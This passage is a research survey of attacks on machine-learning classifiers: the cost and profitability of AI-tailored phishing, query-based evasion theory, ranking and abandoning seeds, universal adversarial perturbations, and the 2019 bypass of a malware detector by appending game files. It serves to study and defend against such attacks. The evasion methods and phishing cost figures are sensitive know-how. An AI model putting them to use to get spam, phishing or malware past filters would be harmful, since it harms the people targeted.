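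| Share who clicked | Generic email | Tailored by AI | Written by people for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The first study is too small to show that AI equals human experts, with about 25 people in each group and standard errors of around 12 percentage points. The experts' emails were also less personal than the AI's, because they drew on what recipients studied or worked on rather than on their latest projects. The generic email was real spam that the researchers reworded until mail programs stopped blocking it, so it probably differed from the others in quality as well as in tailoring.

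The second study is much larger, but its comparison groups differ. Only people with public information online could get a tailored email, while most of those who got a generic one had none. Czybik and colleagues partly corrected for this by sending generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups, with a simple average of about 5.9%. Compared with that average, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7, well below the headline figure of 2.74. This estimate is rough because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

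Surprisingly, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a tailored email, at about 6%, compared with more than 12% for the others. The models reused fewer details from long profiles, which may have made the emails less convincing, but people with a large public presence may also be warier.

A competent criminal would probably do better than 10% today. The university had warned its staff that a test was coming, and the models in both studies are now well out of date.

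Whether tailoring an email for three cents is profitable depends on what a click is worth. At that price, tailoring the 350-million-email campaign would have cost $10.5 million, and 4.5 times as many sales would have brought in $12,600. Phishing for accounts pays better. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. In the German study, tailoring by AI adds about four clicks per hundred emails, so it would bring in about 13 cents per email at a cost of three cents.

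We can use the same data to estimate roughly when human effort is still worth its cost. Seven minutes of human work costs about $4 at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, and it gets 14 more clicks per hundred emails than the AI does.

| Value of a click to the attacker | Most profitable approach |
|---|---|
| Less than about $0.70 | The same email to everyone |
| About $0.70 to $28 | Tailoring by AI |
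| More than about $28 | Tailoring by hand |

The upper threshold depends heavily on wages. At the global average of $2.25 an hour, it falls below $2, though few people at that wage could do the work of a senior phishing researcher. The threshold will rise as models improve, and if AI-written emails come to match the best human ones, the last row will no longer apply to ordinary fraud.

Cheap tailoring shifts Herley's trade-off but doesn't remove it. Many people who weren't worth an hour of a criminal's time are worth spending three cents on, while the most valuable targets still justify human work. Heiding and colleagues make a similar exception for single disruptive emails, such as the one that fooled John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

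Building the tool also costs money. Heiding and colleagues put this at $16,120 and calculate that, at the 54% click rate, an attacker on low wages would need to email 9,878 people to earn it back. With the 10% from the German study, the same formula gives about 69,000 people, which is more than most organisations employ but not many for a criminal gang to email.

Tailoring used to be a fairly good sign that an attacker had a particular victim in mind, but it is no longer reliable. Someone who sends 4,000 individually written emails may have a many-inputs goal, or an any-input goal if one stolen account is enough to get into the network.

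Clicks measure whether an email fools a person, but an email usually has to get past a filter first. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their sender from filtering during the main experiment. When they tested the university's commercial filter on their attacks, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. Some language models can do much better. When Heiding and colleagues asked two models how suspicious their 51 AI-written emails were, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of them and GPT-4o flagged 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

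### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), the best-known study of attackers' habits, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples (carefully optimised inputs). They also ran the study, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, of phishing pages that a detector was uncertain about. In a talk on the work, they gave the number of these pages for July 2022 as about 9,000, rather than 4,600, and said that most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The tricks they found among the rest are decades old.

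This sample could easily miss the most skilled attackers. It includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, while a strong optimised attack aims to make the detector accept a page confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their explanation is economic, like Herley's. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and they have little reason to optimise anything if a blurred logo will do. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attack must get past several layers of filters. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. A spammer with a perfect attack on that model could still fail because the earlier layers block the campaign for its size.

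Human skill matters as well. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal paying for working time might well have preferred the third-placed team's attack.

Later work has added cases but not much evidence about criminals. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews documented attacks and finds that the attacker typically begins by looking for feedback that allows unlimited queries. Its cases include the Proofpoint demonstration and a leak at the face-recognition company Clearview AI that a malicious actor could have exploited. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that academics carried out some of the supposedly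 real-world attacks without malice, and that it isn't clear who would want to carry them out in real life. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it takes this from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it isn't an independent check.

Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Decoys can help fill this gap. Zenity, the security company behind *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, has set up a network of decoy AI agents to watch how people probe and exploit them.

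### Where email is a poor guide

Most of this evidence comes from email because it is cheap to send and easy to study. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message, but an impostor whom a face-recognition gate rejects may have to explain their unusual glasses to a guard. Herley's 2016 paper classifies attacks that require physical proximity as non-scalable, and language models don't make it easier for an attacker to appear in person at a large number of cameras.

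Malware is closer to email, because an attacker can copy a working file or reuse a trick on other files with almost no effort, as in the 2019 bypass of a commercial malware detector. But a malicious file that gets past the detector may run without the attacker having to persuade anyone, so click rates are a poor guide to the damage it will do.

Network intrusion detectors are harder to probe than mail filters because, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out, they aren't designed for outsiders to query. The features they measure also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one independently of the others. The paper argues that the practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model or feedback from it.

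## What it costs to corrupt a chosen input and what it costs to corrupt any input

An attacker who would accept any input can choose the cheapest one, so wider choice ought to make an attack cheaper. The argument has three premises:

1. Corrupting the cheapest input in a set costs no more than corrupting any particular member of the set.
2. Some inputs cost far less to corrupt than others.
3. The attacker can find the cheap inputs without spending much on the expensive ones.

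Premise 1 is certain because, if *c*(*s*) is the cost of corrupting input *s*, the minimum of *c*(*s*) over a set can't exceed *c*(*s*\*) for any *s*\* in that set. The other two premises are empirical, and the size of the saving depends on both.

Suppose that nine inputs out of ten take 1,000 probes each to corrupt and the tenth takes 10. An attacker who knows which one is weak needs 10 probes. An attacker who picks one at random and keeps probing it until it is corrupted needs 901 on average, which is also the average when somebody else names the input. But an attacker who gives each input 10 probes before moving on will corrupt the weak one after 55 probes on average, without knowing in advance which one it is.

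A spammer has to send probes, and each change to an advertisement also reduces its sales. The theory of evasion covers both by considering how many probes an attacker needs to find the least damaging change that evades the filter.

### The least change that works

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, set out the problem for an attacker with one ideal message, the seed *x*⁰, which for a spammer is the email with the best sales pitch. The cost of sending a different message *x* is

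*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰|,

where *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* (such as whether a certain word is present) and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing it. Removing the product's name would have a high *a*ᵢ. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest *a*(*x*) among all the messages that the filter accepts.

The attacker knows the features and the costs, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. They can submit any combination of features, but learn only whether the filter blocks it. They succeed if they find an accepted message with the lowest possible cost, or within a fixed factor of it. Lowd and Meek call a method efficient if the number of probes grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, mainly the number of features.

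Linear filters are easy to attack in this sense if the features can take any numerical value. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same effect. To identify that feature, the attacker finds a message right next to the decision boundary and measures how far each feature has to move before the label flips.

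Features that are only present or absent, like words, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, which means no known method is efficient in every case. When every change counts equally, the attacker can still get within twice the minimum number of changes. They start from the accepted message and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. If some accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current message together, so a replacement would still be available.

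For some classifiers, an attacker has no efficient way to find the input they most want accepted. For example, if a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the attacker knows one but would much prefer the other, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of combinations. An attacker with no preference between the two needs no probes, because they already have a message that works.

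Lowd and Meek tested their method on the naive Bayes and maximum entropy spam filters from their work on good words, with 1,000 runs per filter. Each run began with one spam message and one legitimate message, and the attacker could add or remove any of the 23,000 words in a dictionary.

| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed, median run | 23 | 10 |
| Words changed, worst run | 723 | 49 |
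| Probes, median run | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| Probes, worst run | 6.5 million | 646,000 |

The method never changed more than 1.5 times as many words as necessary, so even a perfect attacker would have had to change at least 482 words in the worst naive Bayes run. Disguising some spam messages therefore takes at least 20 times as many word changes as disguising a typical one, which supports premise 2.

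These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which swapping words between the two messages revealed no word that affected the label. Lowd and Meek remark that the attacker could, at worst, start again with a different pair of emails. A spammer with many advertisements can replace both emails, but one who has to deliver a particular message can replace only the legitimate one.

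### How the number of probes grows

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory beyond linear filters. The attacker's task, which they call near-optimal evasion, is to find an accepted input whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, using as few probes as possible. They assume that the classifier stays fixed and that the attacker can probe any point in feature space.

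Their results cover classifiers whose blocked region or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions of a linear filter are convex. Some anomaly detectors also qualify, such as those that accept everything inside a sphere of normal behaviour.

Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of changes, as before. With *D* features, the points that cost exactly *C* form a diamond around the seed. The diamond has 2*D* corners, and at each corner only one feature has changed, either up or down. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside the diamond because the blocked region is convex, so the minimal cost is at least *C*. If it accepts any corner, the minimal cost is at most *C*. The attacker can therefore test a value of *C* with at most 2*D* probes, then try a larger or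 smaller value.

If the attacker knows at the start that the minimal cost lies between *C*⁺ and *C*⁻, the number of rounds is

*L* = ⌈log₂( log₂(*C*⁻/*C*⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉.

For example, with 1,000 features, bounds that differ by a factor of 1,000, and a tolerance of 10%, *L* is 7, so the attacker needs at most 14,000 probes. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than *D* probes, which is 1,000 here. The table applies their other results to the same example.

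| Classifier | How the attacker measures cost | Growth in probes | With 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum of changes | *D* × *L* | about 7,000 |
| Convex blocked region | Weighted sum of changes | 2*D* × *L* | about 14,000 |
| Convex accepted region | Weighted sum of changes | about *D*⁵ | on the order of 10¹⁵ |
| Convex blocked region | Straight-line distance | exponential in *D* | more than 10³⁷⁹ |

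The third row counts as efficient in theory but would be useless in practice. In the last row, the points at a given cost form a sphere, and ruling out every point on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions takes an enormous number of probes. But that many probes are needed to guarantee a result against the worst possible classifier. An attacker who only needs to stay within some limit doesn't have to prove that no smaller change exists.

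Real attackers also face obstacles that the theory leaves out. Nelson and colleagues mention noisy answers, features the attacker only partly knows, and the need to turn a point in feature space back into a real email. The filter may also change during the search. They add that starting the search from the desired message makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, which is a particular problem for someone who must use that message.

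Neural networks usually don't have convex regions, so the number of queries an attack needs is measured by experiment. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per input. The number needed to corrupt a chosen input has since fallen quickly, to fewer than 1,000 according to the more recent NIST guide.

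A count of queries can still mislead, because some queries are riskier than others. A social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture but ignore any number of harmless ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents attacks on image classifiers that favour less risky queries. These attacks lowered the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

### Finding the weak inputs

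Images also differ in how easy they are to corrupt. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured the smallest change that would flip the label of each image in two standard collections. They classed an image as "attackable" if a change below 0.05 was enough and as "robust" if it took more than 0.39. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a test with 40 attacks in which most images were sensitive to about 10 attacks, but 23 images fell to every attack on every model.

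An attacker can partly predict which images are easy to attack without access to the target classifier. Raina and Gales trained a detector on three image classifiers and used it to identify the attackable images for a fourth, which it had not seen in training. The detector did better than choosing the images that the classifiers were least sure about. The ranking of images by how easy they were to attack was also nearly the same across different attack methods.

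Results for text are less consistent. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Raina and Gales's detector of easily attacked texts again worked on an unseen model, this time with film reviews and tweets, but it failed when they switched to a different attack method. The texts that were easy to attack differed between methods because each method has its own definition of a small change. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, who know which method they plan to use.

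A predicted ranking is useful only if it saves probes. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measured the saving directly. Its numbers are old, but the experiment is still unusually informative because it compares different ways of choosing among the same seeds.

They took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and attacked a "robust" model, one trained to resist such attacks. The attacker could see the model's score for every class, and any wrong label counted as success. The attack kept adjusting each image until it succeeded or reached 4,000 queries. A second experiment used an ordinary model and 100 images from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. In this experiment, the attacker had to obtain the label that the model rated least likely.

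Suya and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the seeds. The attacker could take them at random, or query each seed once and start with those whose scores were already closest to the desired error. The third order runs from the seed that needs the fewest queries to the one that needs the most. It serves only as a benchmark, because an attacker can't know those numbers in advance. The table gives the total number of queries.

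| Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked by score | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 1,000 | 25,005 | 1,070 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 of 1,000 | 261,883 | 3,502 | 2,002 |
| ImageNet, 1 of 100 | 22,178 | 32,490 | 7,492 |
| ImageNet, 10 of 100 | 421,365 | 257,594 | 114,832 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the seeds cut the number of queries needed for ten successful attacks by 96%, to 1,070. The ranking takes one query for each of the 1,000 seeds, so it presumably used most of these, which would leave only about 70 for the attacks.

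On ImageNet, the ranking did worse than random order when the goal was a single success, which is evidence against premise 3. Suya and colleagues suspect that the model fits natural images so closely that its scores on them are weak indicators of how easy they are to attack.

But the published random-order figures appear to be too low. Each one equals the average number of queries per success multiplied by the number of successes wanted minus one half. This lowers the figure for ten successes by only 5%, but it halves the figure for one. The average on ImageNet was 44,354 queries per success, and the ranking needs over a quarter fewer than that. The ranking is still a poor guide on ImageNet, since an attacker who knew in advance which inputs were easiest would have needed only 7,492 queries, but it is probably better than a random order.

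### Giving up early

The same data show that an attacker could use far fewer queries without ranking the seeds, by abandoning difficult ones. If the attacker knew in advance which seeds were easiest, 50 successes on CIFAR-10 would take 581 queries and 100 would take 2,002. The second 50 would therefore take an average of about 28 queries each, so at least 50 of the 1,000 images must be attackable within about 29 queries. An attacker who gave each image 29 queries and then moved on would expect ten successes after about 200 images, using fewer than 6,000 queries. An attacker who persisted with every image would need about 25,000.

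Giving up early wouldn't have worked on ImageNet, where the number of queries needed varied less between images. The attack succeeded on fewer than one image in ten within 13,000 queries, so an attacker who always stopped at that point would have used more queries per success than one who persisted.

Suya and colleagues found a better way to stop an attack early. Their two-phase method begins with a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses local models to alter every seed and sends each altered version to the real system once. The attacker starts the second phase, a search that takes many more queries, only if too few of these succeed. This search begins with the altered images whose scores are most promising.

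On the robust CIFAR-10 model, the two-phase method achieved ten successes in 20 queries. Most of the saving came from trying the cheap attack on many seeds rather than from ranking them:

| Method for ten successes on CIFAR-10 | Queries |
|---|---|
| Random order, persisting with each seed | 24,054 |
| One transfer attempt per seed, random order | 101 |
| One transfer attempt per seed, easiest on the local models first | 20 |

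On ImageNet, the two-phase method found its first success after 28 queries, even though only about 3% of the altered images transferred. A random order would have done about as well, because with three successes among 100 images, the first should come after about 25 attempts. The attacker therefore saved tens of thousands of queries without being able to tell which inputs were vulnerable. This means a weaker version of premise 3 is enough, in which the attacker can test each input with few queries but may not be able to predict which ones are vulnerable.

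This depends on having good local models. Suya and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had local models for the same task, which is realistic for common image classes but less so for a company's private fraud detector. They also assumed full access to the scores, though they expected the method to help attackers with less access.

### What the attacker has to preserve

All these estimates of effort assume a limit on how the attacker may change the input, and a different limit can affect the effort more than a different starting input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker must preserve and who chooses the starting input.

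| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that people can't tell from the original | Not the attacker | No convincing real case found |
| Any version that keeps the content | Not the attacker | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | The attacker | Walking past guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
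| Anything that carries the required content | The attacker | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has a chosen-input goal, because viewers want that particular match. But viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so the streamer can change the picture a great deal. A spammer usually has more choice, since any message that delivers the advertisement will do. The group of banned people in Gilmer and colleagues' face recognition example has an any-input goal, because it wants to get "any one of their number" inside.

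Most research on defences assumes a much more restricted attacker than these. In nearly every paper that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker received a random image and could make only small changes to its pixels. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and found none. Many attackers would benefit from a subtler change, but they could settle for a more obvious one or start from a different input.

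Even a chosen input can take very few queries to corrupt if the attacker isn't limited to small pixel changes. One well-known model for reading handwritten digits was designed to resist such changes. When Suya and colleagues attacked it within that limit, they succeeded on only 7.5% of the digits and failed on the rest after 4,000 queries each. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which left the digit easy to read, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Their attack started from a fixed digit and did not use the model's weights, architecture or training data.

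Attackers who don't mind which input the system gets wrong may not have to alter any. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system misclassifies one. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Suya and colleagues trained was 93.1% accurate, so the first error should come after about 15 images. Their experiments didn't include this attack, because they started only from images that the model classified correctly. A defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, as many do, makes the test set attack easier even if it makes small changes to inputs less effective.

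This kind of attack takes almost no skill. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had used to fool a phone app that identifies hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They also point out that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a particular stop sign could knock it over, which achieves a chosen-input goal without fooling a classifier.

### What each goal requires

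The robust CIFAR-10 experiment gives a rough estimate of the effort each of the three goals takes. All the figures are for the method that starts from images altered on local models.

| Goal | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-input, with a random seed | 1,652 on average | 65% chance of success |
| Any-input, with 1,000 seeds | 1.4 on average | One success |
| Many-inputs, with 1,000 seeds | about 1.66 million | About 650 successes |

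The exact ratios are specific to this experiment, but the requirements behind them are more general.

| Goal | Knowledge | Probes | Freedom to alter inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-input | How the system treats inputs close to the seed, from probes or a good local model | Often hundreds or thousands on similar inputs, with no certainty of success | Enough to get this seed across the boundary |
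| Any-input | A way to predict or cheaply test which inputs are weak | Sometimes only a few, spread over different inputs | Little, or none if the system already makes errors |
| Many-inputs | A weakness that many inputs share, or a separate attack on each | Grows with the number of successes wanted | Enough for the difficult inputs as well as the easy ones |

Attacking many inputs can take more queries than either of the other goals because the attacker runs out of easy inputs. For an attacker who knew in advance which CIFAR-10 images were weakest, the ten weakest took about three queries each, the next ten took about nine, and the second 50 took 28.

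Failed attacks use even more queries. When Suya and colleagues attacked all 1,000 images from the original seeds, about 36% of the attacks failed, each after using the full 4,000 queries. These failures accounted for more than 80% of the 1.7 million queries. An any-input attacker can avoid such images, and a chosen-input attacker has to deal with at most one.

If one discovery works on many inputs, as a good list of words or a universal perturbation does, the attacker can spread the effort of finding it across them. Otherwise the attacker has to search separately for each input, and the growing number of probes gives the defender more chances to notice.

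An attacker who targets many inputs and is satisfied with a modest share of them can still need few queries per success. With the two-phase method, 100 successes on CIFAR-10 took 826 queries, or about eight each. An attacker who needed one of the hardest images would have failed even with 4,000 queries.

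## Single changes that corrupt many inputs

Some changes work on many inputs, but whether an attacker reuses a change is separate from how many inputs they want misjudged. Suya and colleagues wanted many images misjudged, but searched for a new change for each one. A spy who knows a trick that gets most malware past a detector might use it on only one file, sent to one company. The spy might prefer to use it only once, because the trick stops being useful as soon as the defender learns about it.

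If finding a reusable change takes effort *F* and tailoring a change takes effort *c* per input, reuse takes less effort for anyone attacking more than *F*/*c* inputs, assuming neither method fails. But copying a reusable change that someone else has found takes almost no effort, so reuse may be the easiest option even for a single input.

### Universal perturbations

The same change can get many spam messages past the linear filter. Adding "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks" lowers the score of any message that lacks those words by 1.9, so every such spam message that originally scored below 1.9 gets through. It is less obvious that a similar change should exist for a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

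Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that it does. They looked for a fixed pattern *v* that meets two conditions:

‖*v*‖ ≤ ξ and P(*f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *f* is the classifier and *x* is an image drawn at random from the population. The limit ξ caps the size of the pattern, and δ is the share of images on which it may fail. With δ = 0.2, the pattern has to change the label of at least 80% of images. The share it actually changes is its fooling rate. This differs slightly from an error rate, because it compares the new label with the old one and so counts some images that the network had already misclassified.

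A "universal" pattern therefore doesn't have to work on every image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, note that there is no natural cutoff for how many images it must work on. The fooling rate is roughly what an attacker targeting many inputs wants to maximise, but here every image must get the same change. That condition can't help the attacker, because changes of the same size tailored to each image would work on every image where *v* works and on some where it doesn't.

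Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern from changes to individual images:

1. Start with a blank pattern *v*.
2. Add *v* to an image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that takes this image across the decision boundary, and add that change to *v*.
4. If *v* is now too large, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
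5. Work through all the images, and repeat until *v* changes enough of their labels.

They built the patterns from 10,000 images, ten from each ImageNet class, and tested the patterns on 50,000 others. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the patterns were almost invisible. The table gives each pattern's fooling rate on the network it was built for, and the range of its rates on the five other networks.

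| Network used to build the pattern | Same network | Other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Even for the pair of networks where the attack transferred least well, a pattern built on one changed 39% of the labels assigned by the other, which the attacker never queried. The networks are about a decade old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

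The attacker doesn't need much data. A pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Processing the images in a different order produces a different pattern, so if one pattern fails on the attacker's chosen image, the attacker can try another, though both may fail on the same images.

### Why one pattern works on so many images

The smallest change that flips an image's label points toward the nearest part of the decision boundary. In a linear filter with two labels, this direction is the same for every message, which is why one list of words works on so many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction for many images and found that most of these directions lay close to a small shared set. A random pattern drawn from the 100 leading shared directions changed nearly 38% of labels on new images, compared with about 10% for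 a random pattern of the same size chosen without regard to those directions.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the comparison with linear filters by removing a network's non-linear parts. They then worked out which pattern would most reduce the score of a given class and used it on the original network. The method took seconds and required no images. The patterns, one for each class, changed 34–51% of labels on five ImageNet networks. They also found that a flat surface closely fitted 38 of the 81 class boundaries they examined in a small network that reads handwritten digits.

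Moosavi-Dezfooli and others later related universal perturbations to the curvature of the boundary, according to both Park and colleagues and *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It isn't obvious how this explanation fits with the evidence for flatness, although a boundary could be nearly flat in most directions and curved in a few.

The average fooling rate can mislead an attacker who wants to fool a network on one particular image. On VGG-16, the patterns that Gupta and colleagues computed had an average rate of 46%, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. Mostly the same classes had low rates on a second network. Benz and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with a single pattern for all classes, which lowered a network's accuracy on other CIFAR-10 classes but not on birds.

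Gupta and colleagues' attacker has to know an image's true class to pick the right pattern. Some attackers do know it. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter knows what the picture shows. Benz and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say that patterns of this kind can't be used in practice because the true class is unknown when the system is running.

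### How universal perturbations differ from tailored ones

Park and colleagues compared perturbations tailored to one input with universal ones, each designed to produce a particular wrong label. When they magnified the tailored perturbations, they saw only noise. The universal ones contained recognisable shapes, such as birds' heads in a pattern meant to produce the label "bird". The patches that looked most like the target class also had the strongest effect.

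Universal patterns also tolerate misplacement. When Park and colleagues shifted the perturbations by more than eight pixels, a tailored one did no better than chance, while the universal ones kept some of their effect. This should matter to an attacker who can't control exactly where the pattern appears in the picture.

The universal patterns were weaker in other respects. Park and colleagues perturbed training images towards randomly chosen wrong labels, relabelled them to match, and trained new networks on them, so the perturbations were the only useful clue to the label. Networks trained on tailored perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal ones. Guessing would give 10%. Tailored perturbations apparently use many faint image features that are really associated with a class, while universal ones use only a few.

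Other networks rely on many of the same regularities, which may be why tailored perturbations also transferred better in these tests. So an attacker who targets one chosen image and has no access to the real system would probably do better to tailor a perturbation on their own model than to reuse a universal one.

Universal perturbations are also easier to defend against. In an early attempt, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images containing ten fixed patterns, but a new pattern still changed 76% of its labels, down from 94%. Later methods keep updating the patterns while the network trains. Benz and colleagues used a separate pattern for each class and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Their results for one network are below.

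| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, universal attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary images | CIFAR-100, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 20.9% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Against tailored changes | 83.8% | 82.6% | 56.2% | 54.7% |
| Against universal changes, by class | 93.6% | 93.0% | 70.3% | 68.2% |

Training against tailored changes also stops most universal attacks, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Training against universal changes lowers it by about one point on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100. Benz and colleagues tested the network in the last row only against universal changes, so its result doesn't show how well it would resist a change tailored to one image.

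### Corrupting some classes and sparing the rest

A pattern that corrupts nearly every label is easy to notice. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) therefore designed patterns in *CD-UAP* that corrupt only the labels of chosen classes, even though the attacker adds them to every image. This is a many-inputs goal in which *S* contains the images from the chosen classes, and images outside *S* must keep their labels.

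A pattern built only from images of the chosen classes also causes errors in other classes. When Zhang and colleagues built one for five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63 points on those classes and by 54 points on the others. They then optimized the pattern both to change labels in the chosen classes and to preserve them elsewhere, drawing half of the images in each step from each group. With this method, accuracy fell by 49 points on the chosen classes and by 17 points on the others.

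The next table shows some of their results, converted to error rates, before and after adding the pattern. The aircraft and space-object groups each contain three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Chosen classes | Network | Error on chosen classes | Error on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 9% → 91% | 8% → 18% |
| Five of 100, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 35% → 84% | 30% → 46% |
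| Aircraft, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 14% → 93% | 22% → 38% |
| Space objects, ImageNet | VGG-16 | 43% → 63% | 28% → 47% |

The method works well for aircraft but hardly at all for space objects on VGG-16, where the error rose about as much on other images as on space objects. It also transfers unreliably between models. An aircraft pattern built on VGG-16 lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on aircraft by less than one point, while one built on ResNet-152 lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 55 points on aircraft and 25 on everything else.

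Zhang and colleagues argue that sparing the other classes makes an attack less suspicious, but they didn't test whether anybody would notice it. The aircraft pattern is certainly less conspicuous than their best pattern against all classes, which changed 90% of ResNet-152's labels. It still adds 16 errors for every 100 pictures of other things, so an operator who checked even a modest sample of labels would probably see that something was wrong. An attacker can make the attack less noticeable by giving the second objective more weight, though this causes fewer errors in the chosen classes.

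Many attackers don't need this kind of pattern, because someone who uploads their own pictures can perturb only those of aircraft. Sparing other classes matters when the attacker can't choose which images the pattern affects, for example when the pattern is on a transparent film over a camera lens.

### A reusable change against a commercial malware detector

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight announced a reusable change that worked on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product in everyday use that was then owned by BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to score files as malicious or harmless. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* reports that Skylight studied how the product worked and found that it appeared to give more favourable scores to files associated with a certain video game. The researchers added harmless material from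 the game to known malware, without altering the malicious code.

The researchers tested 384 malicious files, including widely used hacking tools and well-known families of malware. SecurityWeek reported that over 83% got past the detector. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reported almost 90%, and said that all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 got through. In many cases the score rose from −900 (clearly malicious) to +900 (harmless).

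The company first said it was checking whether the result was genuine or came from a misconfigured product. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed a problem but said it "was not a universal bypass as reported". It said the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company fixed its cloud service at once and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

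The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, gives a success rate of about 85% from the researchers' tests and 50% from Cylance's own. An attack with either success rate could count as universal, because the term has no agreed cutoff. Cylance's objection is partly about whether a file that fools the neural network also gets past the rest of the product. Proofpoint made a similar, fair point about its spam filter. But a trick that works half the time is still very useful to an attacker with many malware files.

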